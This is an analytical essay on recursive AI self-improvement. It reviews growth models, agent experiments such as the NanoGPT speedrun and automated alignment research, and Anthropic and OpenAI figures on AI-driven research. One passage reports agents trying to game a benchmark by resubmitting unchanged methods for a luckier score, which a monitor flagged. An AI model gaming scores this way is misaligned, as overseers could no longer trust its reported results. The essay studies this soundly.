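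The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both ranges extend well below 1. A runaway occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so a shortage of compute for either could lower the odds of a runaway.

For an AI that already matches people at every research task, the condition on capability no longer applies and only efficiency matters. An r of 1.07 is barely enough. If the first doubling took four months, the limit date would be seven and a half years away.

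Part of Eth and Davidson's estimate of r comes from new abilities, which count as quality. This weakens the reply to the stall argument in its purest form, in which AI researchers keep getting cheaper to run but never become better than people. If the allowance for new abilities doubled the upper end of their range, removing it would lower that end from 2 to about 1. The population of AI researchers would still grow enormously and research would still go much faster than now, but the pace would probably not keep accelerating.

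Forecasts of a large runaway usually assume that AIs become better thinkers as well as faster and more numerous. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a millionfold gain in software might mean. A company that began with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, would end up with 30 million at 120 times human speed. The millionfold gain would produce only 1,000 times as many AIs, each four times as fast. If the gains multiply, a factor of 250 remains for better thinking. Greenblatt imagines these AIs surpassing the best expert by three times the gap between that expert and a median one.

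### Whether progress would stay narrow

A loop can also accelerate AI research while having little effect elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Algorithmic efficiency can accelerate even if only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because AI does best on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Agents of this kind might raise benchmark scores for a long time and still lack the "taste" or vision to find a major new idea.

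Even within AI research, improving the easy parts may speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose running a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. If it makes that process free, the total cost halves and can't fall further until somebody improves the other. Some processes are also near their limits. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double its speed.

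*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect narrow progress. Reed argues that AIs become good at what they can practice, and that AI companies lack practice material for most tasks. Code is an exception because the text is the work. For most jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. A model that has read plenty of advice about the card game Dominion can write persuasively about strategy and still play badly.

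Reed doesn't think more efficient learning or simulation would solve this. More efficient learning doesn't help where there are no data. AI researchers in a data center could not tell whether a simulated negotiation was realistic, and some of the information they need doesn't exist until real customers or opponents react. He concludes that superhuman ability outside coding will come mainly from putting AI to work in the economy, which is slow and expensive.

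This is Kelly's objection to pure thinking, applied to skills. It is fairly persuasive about how soon an automated laboratory could run a company or win an election, but it gives the stall argument little support, since Reed accepts that AI can practice coding. It would affect AI research itself if, as Reed suspects, finding a better general way to learn required practice on many kinds of real problems. Cunningham and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that a narrow system built to raise benchmark scores might happen to find a method that lets models learn quickly on the job.

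People are some evidence for that possibility, since many adults learn to negotiate from a modest number of attempts without having practiced as infants. An AI that learned equally well would still have to make those attempts with real people, who wouldn't respond any sooner if the AI thought faster. Copies would help more than speed. A million copies working in different firms for a week would collect about 19,000 years of experience, and their owner could use it to train the next version if the firms agreed to share it.

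## Experiments in which AI agents try to improve AI systems

Growth models depend on how much AI systems can contribute to AI research, which economists have mostly had to infer from the work of human researchers. Several experiments from 2026 measure this contribution more directly by giving AI agents a system to improve, a budget and a deadline.

### A contest to train a small model faster

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. By April 2026 they had set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Some of their ideas also work at larger scale, such as the Muon optimizer, a training method that first appeared in the third record and has since been used to train much bigger models such as Kimi K2.

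METR (2026) ran six models as autonomous agents, starting from the 78th record, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of experiments on 32 chips. METR then re-ran the agents' solutions many times, because training times vary by chance and a lucky run looks like an improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had not made training any faster. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made it about 1% and 1.5% faster.

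To estimate how much human work the same gains would take, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contestants and had a language model judge the effort behind each record. Both methods gave very roughly 16 hours for each 1% speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. By that estimate, the best agents achieved what a person would in two or three working days.

METR summarizes the comparison as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. At smaller budgets the agent would achieve more than the person, and at larger budgets it would achieve less.

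| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon for Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The horizon is very sensitive to the human cost, which METR thinks it has probably underestimated. One contestant also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that contestants reported on average for the six records METR asked about.

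The human figure also excludes the cost of chips, although each contestant spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on them across all their records. In most of the agents' runs, experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost, so a run that used its full $10,000 spent only $1,000 to $3,000 on the model. That is no more than METR's estimate of the cost of human labor for a similar gain. METR concedes that its set-up was wasteful, but doubts that the agents could have achieved more with a cheaper one.

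The agents mainly lacked ideas. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of their changes good enough to accept, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to the same few settings. Its best idea, a faster way of feeding text to the chips, came from measuring how long each training step took. People run short of ideas too. The contestants spent most of their time on approaches that failed, and one said the bottleneck was ideas rather than compute.

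An agent can beat a person on a $1,000 budget, but a second run doesn't double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so they do well at first and then run out, while people keep finding other kinds. If so, more copies of the same agent would use up the same improvements sooner without finding new kinds.

The human contestants' results give more support for a runaway. As they cut training time from three minutes to one and a half, the labor needed for each further 1% reduction hardly changed. This corresponds to a k of about 1 in the earlier model of chip design, meaning that problems don't get harder. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. In any case, the agents improved the training code for a small model that can't do research, and left their own models unchanged.

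Agents have also contributed to the contest itself. In an earlier note, METR (2026) found four records credited to both a person and an AI agent. None involved a deep new idea, but most of the recent human records didn't either. One of the agents, Station, noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, an error people had missed for months.

### Newer agents, longer runs and more compute

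These results are already somewhat dated. As The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out, METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, reports results for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. On four of its tasks, the model consistently did better than the experts at lower cost, counting both chips and salaries. People didn't become more cost-effective at any budget tested, so the model had no well-defined expenditure horizon on those tasks.

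METR had anticipated this possibility. If it held across all of frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions. Four tasks cover only a small part of it, and the human scores varied widely. But it would be a mistake to treat METR's $3,300 as a stable limit on what agents can do.

*Infrathon* (2026) offers evidence on whether to use one persistent researcher or several copies. Its agents try to speed up the software that AI models run on. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each worked on six tasks, both in one long run and in two or four shorter, independent runs that together used the same amount of chip time. The long run beat the best of the short runs in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all four that involved whole systems. The short runs were competitive on individual operations, the smallest kind of task, and Claude did better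 with them on both such tasks.

This fits the earlier suspicion that a single mind gains by learning from its failures, though short runs that could share their results might have done better.

More compute doesn't necessarily help. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents trained language models other than the ones they ran on, each with a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). The amount of compute an agent used correlated weakly and negatively (−0.21) with people's ratings of its model, and hardly at all with its progress on benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 GPU-hours, yet people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000. Ten agents are too few to establish much, and a better agent may need less compute. Still, these agents seem to have been limited more by their judgment about training than by compute.

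### Research questions without a score

Much research has no automatic score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when the data in a table have shifted away from what a model expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a publishable paper, with $3,000 of credit for the model and further credit for chips. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

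They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering well, surveying the literature, repairing failing machines and running hundreds of experiments with very little help. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets and gave up on them too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no suitable detector existed.

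This casts some doubt on the claim that extra subjective time can make up for ordinary judgment. Both agents had time to start again, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Reviewing software repeatedly rejected their drafts, often for reasons the human graders also gave later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They evidently had access to better criticism than they could use, although Kirgis and colleagues can't say how well the software can tell good papers from bad, since it never reviewed a good one.

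Trial runs in which the model didn't reason at length before acting produced much worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively expect further improvement from more reasoning at each step, but not from giving the agent more days. When they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, largely on trying different hypotheses. It found a real data set that the first agent had not used, but otherwise failed in much the same way.

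Judgment was the main limit here, and neither the models nor the code around them improved. However, two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. They also note that nobody knows how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended questions like these.

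### Ten failures with a score to improve

The same model did much better when it had a score to aim for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behavior in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one chip, and received scores on several benchmarks. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluation disqualified any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

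The agents found methods that reduced all ten behaviors. The methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, and the human researchers closed 20%. Running five agents for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each cost about $130, excluding chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

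Chen and colleagues nevertheless caution against comparing the two results directly, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods for each problem, so some of it is luck. The humans contributed about four untested ideas per problem, while the agents had tried about 20 methods by the time they overtook them, assuming they produced methods at a steady rate over 48 hours. A fairer test would let human researchers use the same rapid cycle of training and scoring.

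The agents' advantage seems to have come more from testing than from originality. Nearly all (98%) of their methods for reducing flattery trained the small model on corrected versions of its own answers, an approach based on earlier research. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results. Sharing results may have helped. Agents working on flattery closed 23% of the gap when they could read each other's results and 17% when they couldn't, but each figure comes from a single run.

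The main limit on the experiment was therefore checking whether methods worked. Good benchmarks already existed for these behaviors, and each test was quick. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that only appear during days of work, because each test would take much longer. The agents also sometimes tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because agents had tried to resubmit an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

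Unlike in the speedrun, the agents could be improving a model close to their own level. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The training changed the underlying model, but it was meant to improve the model's behavior, and nobody tested whether the model had become a better researcher.

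*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports a similar success on the more technical problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The agents also outperformed human researchers, and were again scored on their task performance. Such success doesn't extend to every research question, since Opus 4.8 had the engineering skills for the two NeurIPS questions and still couldn't answer them.

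### Programs that improve the code around a model

In the *Self-Taught Optimizer* (2023), Eric Zelikman and colleagues wrote a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of another program and keeps the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code. On a task that involved finding a hidden rule in noisy data, the improver's average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral.

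The difference is a small-scale example of how the quality of a model's ideas can limit improvement even when the procedure stays the same. GPT-4 could suggest useful ways to organize a search, including methods that imitate evolution. The weaker models' changes made the improver worse on average than the simple version they had started from, so more rounds did not help. The language model itself never changed, so Zelikman and colleagues did not regard the experiment as full recursive self-improvement.

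AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies a similar search to practical problems. It keeps a collection of programs, has language models propose changes and uses automatic tests to decide which versions to build on. Genewein and colleagues credit it with improving production chip circuits, as well as with the faster matrix multiplication already mentioned. Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up part of the software for training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself uses, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

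AlphaEvolve improved the process of making the next model without changing the models it was running on. This is a real feedback loop, but a weak one, since it would take about 70 independent savings of 1% to halve the training time. AlphaEvolve's main limit is that it can only work on problems for which a program can score the answers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a slightly later system, changes the agent more directly. It keeps a branching archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and scores them on programming tasks. Its developers reported that changes such as better editing tools raised the share of real software problems it could solve from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed fixed, and Kirgis and colleagues note that parts of the search did too. The system could therefore improve how an agent used its abilities, but the ideas still came from the model, and the programming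 tests determined which ones counted as progress.

### When one improvement makes the next one easier

A higher score after several rounds doesn't by itself make a process recursive in an interesting sense. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a stricter criterion, "positive recursive gain". It has two conditions. A system must help produce its successor, and the successor must then be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. If W(x, q) is the least work that system x needs for an improvement of size q, the first version of the second condition is

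W(successor, q) < W(producer, q)

Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one generation to the next. They can't continue forever at the same q, because work that starts at w₀ steps can shrink at most w₀ − 1 times before it reaches one step. A longer series must involve larger improvements or different limits on the available information.

The criterion for recursive gain is based on total work, not calendar time. Running the same system ten times as fast, or running a thousand copies of it, doesn't count as recursive gain because it doesn't reduce the work an improvement takes. Sunehag points out that progress can still accelerate if society puts enough extra resources into it, even if each improvement takes more work than the last. Speed and copies could therefore prevent the predicted stall without any recursive gain.

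Gains in efficiency, by contrast, can be recursive even if no AI writes a better paper. In Eth and Davidson's toy model, each doubling of software efficiency halves the computing needed to write a paper. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, it needs only three-quarters as much computing, and the system shows recursive gain. If it takes three times as many, it needs one and a half times as much computing, and there is no recursive gain. In this model, Sunehag's condition is equivalent to an r above 1 for a system that can already do all the research.

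A system doesn't need much intelligence to meet the criterion. Sunehag describes a simple search program that sorts a catalogue as it looks things up, so each later round of searching takes less computation. The program meets the criterion for a limited number of rounds, so a claim of recursive gain is much weaker than a claim of runaway improvement.

METR's speedrun results meet part of the criterion. Opus 4.8 found improvements that Opus 4.1 could not find with the same maximum budget, but METR didn't measure how much the older model had helped to build the newer one. Sonnet 5 did help to train a version of Opus 4.8, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare how well the two could make the next improvement. The *Self-Taught Optimizer* comes closer to meeting the criterion, because the improver was better at improving programs after GPT-4 rewrote it, though only the code around the model had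 changed.

To test for recursive gain in a model itself, researchers could have one model help train another, then give both the same new research problem and the same budget. They would also need to train a version without the first model's help to tell whether any gain came from the AI or from the people who worked with it.

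## What AI companies report about large numbers of fast agents

The leading AI companies already use thousands of agents to help build their next models, while people still choose most of the goals. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures on this work. Their agents are fast and numerous but worse than a good researcher at deciding what to do, so the two companies partly resemble the hypothetical AutomatedCorp. But neither company can observe how it would have progressed without the agents, and most of the figures come from firms that sell the agents.

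### Code, experiments and next steps at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The two figures also seem slightly inconsistent. If Claude doesn't write a fifth of an eightfold output, that fifth is still 1.6 times what an engineer produced in 2024, yet engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work instead of typing. This is partly because the remaining lines include automatically generated files, and because Anthropic can't trace everything Claude writes.

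Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modeled what an eightfold rise in code implies. By Amdahl's law, if coding takes half an engineer's time and every project needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only double the number of finished projects and the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers now produce more code per project, and the extra lines are probably worth less than the old ones. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, likewise guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

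Some of the new work would not have been done without AI agents. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Counting this as four years of research labor gained would overstate the benefit, because nobody was going to spend four years on those errors.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so Anthropic warns against treating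 it as a real training speed-up. In the NanoGPT contest, where people had already spent two years removing inefficiencies, the best agents METR tested gained about 1.5%.

In a third test, Anthropic measured judgment using 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

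The researcher is known to have chosen badly at these moments. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates applied to Mythos Preview, the researcher would have to choose badly at more than two-thirds of all moments for the judge to prefer the model's suggestions more than half the time. The improvement between models is evidence of better judgment, but the test doesn't justify replacing the researcher with the model. A sensible use would be to let the model object when a session seems to be going wrong.

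### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, reports that the index divides the work into 378 kinds of task and rates each on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", meaning that it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

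Claude led 1% of the work in March, 12% in May and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

Claude made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, and Anthropic compared them with ratings by staff. Claude's ratings matched the staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and were within one level of them 97% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. This makes it unlikely that Claude was rating carelessly or wildly inflating its own role, but it doesn't rule out a bias that Claude and the staff share, such as crediting the AI for work that people had to specify carefully first.

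The index also measures who does a task, not how much the task matters. Epoch AI's map of the work at frontier companies, which Globaia reproduces, has 62 tasks. AI already leads in writing code, generating training data and launching runs. Deciding what to work on, what to release and how to allocate compute are still at level 1, where AI helps people think but people decide. AI could lead nine-tenths of the tasks on such a map without leading any of the few that set the direction of the work.

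The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform. AutomatedCorp had 200,000, nearly seven times as many. Working day and night, 30,000 agents put in as many hours as 126,000 people with 40-hour weeks.

The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, about one per agent every 80 seconds. That is not obviously faster than a person at a keyboard, though one decision may involve writing a whole file or waiting for a test to finish. If the agents spend much of their time waiting, running time is a poor measure of how much thinking they do.

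### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means an AI that completes clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The "direction" an agent receives can include a lot of help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The claim to have an intern is therefore compatible with an agent that often needs correcting during a single day's work. However, an intervention might be only one sentence, and the agent could still save the researcher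 most of the work.

Use of the agents has grown quickly. By mid-August the median member of OpenAI's research organization used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Four hours of human work would cost $600 at the $150 an hour METR assumed for the speedrun. Before June the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That is only about what one agent per person would provide by running around the clock. Most researchers evidently don't keep many agents running all the time, although some run four or more at once.

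Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's stock of chips grew considerably over the same period, which would probably have raised the number of experiments anyway. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

### From productivity to progress

The stall argument depends on whether all this output makes the models improve faster. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also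 thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

A fourfold gain in each person's output need not make progress four times as fast. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise about another tenfold, to roughly 40-fold, to double overall progress. The post argues that this is far too pessimistic. It guesses that a fivefold "serial labor acceleration", in which everyone gets through their work five times as fast, as if their minds had sped up, would be enough. It puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at about eightfold.

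If progress is proportional to a fixed power of productivity, these estimates lead to very different predictions. The last column uses the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the autumn.

| Productivity gain needed to double progress | Progress with a 4-fold gain | Progress with a 12-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40-fold (Anthropic) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 8-fold (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
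| 5-fold (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |

Reported speed-ups have risen since. Anthropic reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times for a later Haiku model, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AutomatedCorp he describes would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast as normal.

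METR published the most thorough estimate on November 5, 2026, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included models that the company had not released. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the recent pace is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

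METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. The AI Futures Project inferred that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7 if contributions multiply. That is close to the prediction for a 12-fold gain in the first row of the table and well below the others. This match does not show that Anthropic's pessimistic conversion was right. Employees using the most capable internal model reported the 12-fold gain in informal polls and interviews, and they may have exaggerated. The gain is also double what they had reported a few months earlier, while the 1.9 is an average over a whole year.

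The finding on pace also has weaknesses. Globaia notes that adding other companies' models to the earlier trend reduces the speed-up to 1.4 times. That lower figure would be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and its faster progress was partly catching up. The scores also cover tasks with clear answers, on which agents do best. Still, Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the feedback loop was too weak to sustain itself predates these results. The doubling is also hard to reconcile with the stall argument, which predicts progress at about the human pace.

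### Three ways to explain the gap

Staff report working 12 times as fast, but the models improve perhaps twice as fast. Exaggeration can explain some of the difference. Weak research taste, scarce compute or delay could explain the rest, alone or together.

If taste is the problem, the agents are running many experiments that were not worth running. The index and OpenAI's figures fit this, since people still do nearly all the planning. Anthropic's employees similarly say that people have the ideas and models implement and test them. The company also has far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue, which makes choosing among them more important.

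Anthropic answers that breakthroughs like the transformer come years apart, and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Each person could direct much more of this work even if Claude never acquired good taste. This seems a good reason to expect faster progress, but people would still have limited time to make choices. One person choosing for 50 agents has a fiftieth as much time for each choice, and Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Some evidence suggests that models can learn to choose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

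The compute explanation is that researchers finish their code sooner and then wait for chips. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the difference, so researchers evidently had other uses ready for most of the chips. But any well-run company would try to keep expensive machines busy, and using the chips doesn't show that the extra experiments taught researchers much.

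METR saw no clear bottleneck in compute, algorithms or data over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about these several times during the investigation. This doesn't refute the compute explanation, because scarce chips could turn a 12-fold gain in labor into a twofold gain in progress and still allow a threefold gain next year, particularly if the company keeps buying more chips.

Delay is the simplest explanation. A model's score reflects research done months earlier, including work by older agents. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's use of the index, makes this point about Mythos Preview, whose improvement Anthropic credited to advances by human researchers. The last three models METR examined finished training between July and October 2026. If research takes six months to reach a finished model, a model completed in September mostly benefited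 from work done in March, when Claude led 1% of the research. Claude's larger contributions in July and August would not affect scores until early 2027.

The growing share of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI supports this. But the same scores could come from a single jump. An average pace of 1.9 over a year could be a steady 1.9, or 1.3 in the first half and 2.5 in the second. Earlier accelerations have had one-time causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures sped up after 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, a technique that people invented. When Mythos appeared, *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on GreaterWrong, suggested that an unusually large training run might have produced a temporary jump. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration at Anthropic.

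Whether each gain speeds up the next matters for forecasts. Globaia reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate if the present pace continued, and four to five years' worth if gains compounded.

### Data that could tell the explanations apart

Chan and colleagues propose that companies and outside researchers track automation with a set of measures instead of relying on benchmarks, which mostly test software engineering. The measures include how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its compute, and the capital share, which is the part of the research budget spent on things like chips instead of people. They also suggest staff surveys and randomized trials that compare people with AI systems. They stress that no single measure is enough.

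That is clearly true here, because several of the measures would move the same way under rival explanations. If researchers spend more of the day choosing experiments, taste may have become the bottleneck, or the agents may just have taken over everything else. A rising capital share could mean that compute is replacing labor or that the company can't do without it, the ambiguity that already produced opposite results in Whitfill and Wu's study. More revealing patterns would be these:

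| Explanation | Result that would support it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak research taste | The same agents learn more from the same chips when skilled people choose the experiments | Randomized trials, with a count of useful results per experiment |
| Scarce compute | Extra chips help a lot, while better choices help little | Division of compute, and time that finished code waits for chips |
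| Delay | Models improve faster a fixed number of months after AI takes on more of the work | Monthly automation ratings, training dates and scores of all models, including unreleased ones |

One trial could test the first two explanations. A company could give similar research problems to identical teams of agents, let people choose the experiments for half of the teams, and give twice as many chips to half of the teams in each group. If human choices raised the number of useful results much more than extra chips did, taste would be the better explanation. If human choices helped only the teams with extra chips, both would matter. Chan and colleagues warn that trials comparing people with AI take much more effort than the other measures. This one would also use up the chips and expert time that companies value most.

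Testing for a delay requires a longer record, because a few months of ratings and a handful of models can't show whether one follows the other. Cunningham and colleagues also ask companies to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. That share would be especially useful, because lines of code and hours of running time don't distinguish technical advances from code cleanup.

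More data may still not settle the argument about acceleration. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that experts who disagree start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each side may be able to explain the same figures. After a year of doubled progress, someone who thinks compute is the real limit could argue that agents had found the easy savings first.

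Much of the evidence is also unavailable to outsiders. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from the published assessment, including the analysis of bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He promised a company report within weeks on the pace of Anthropic's progress.
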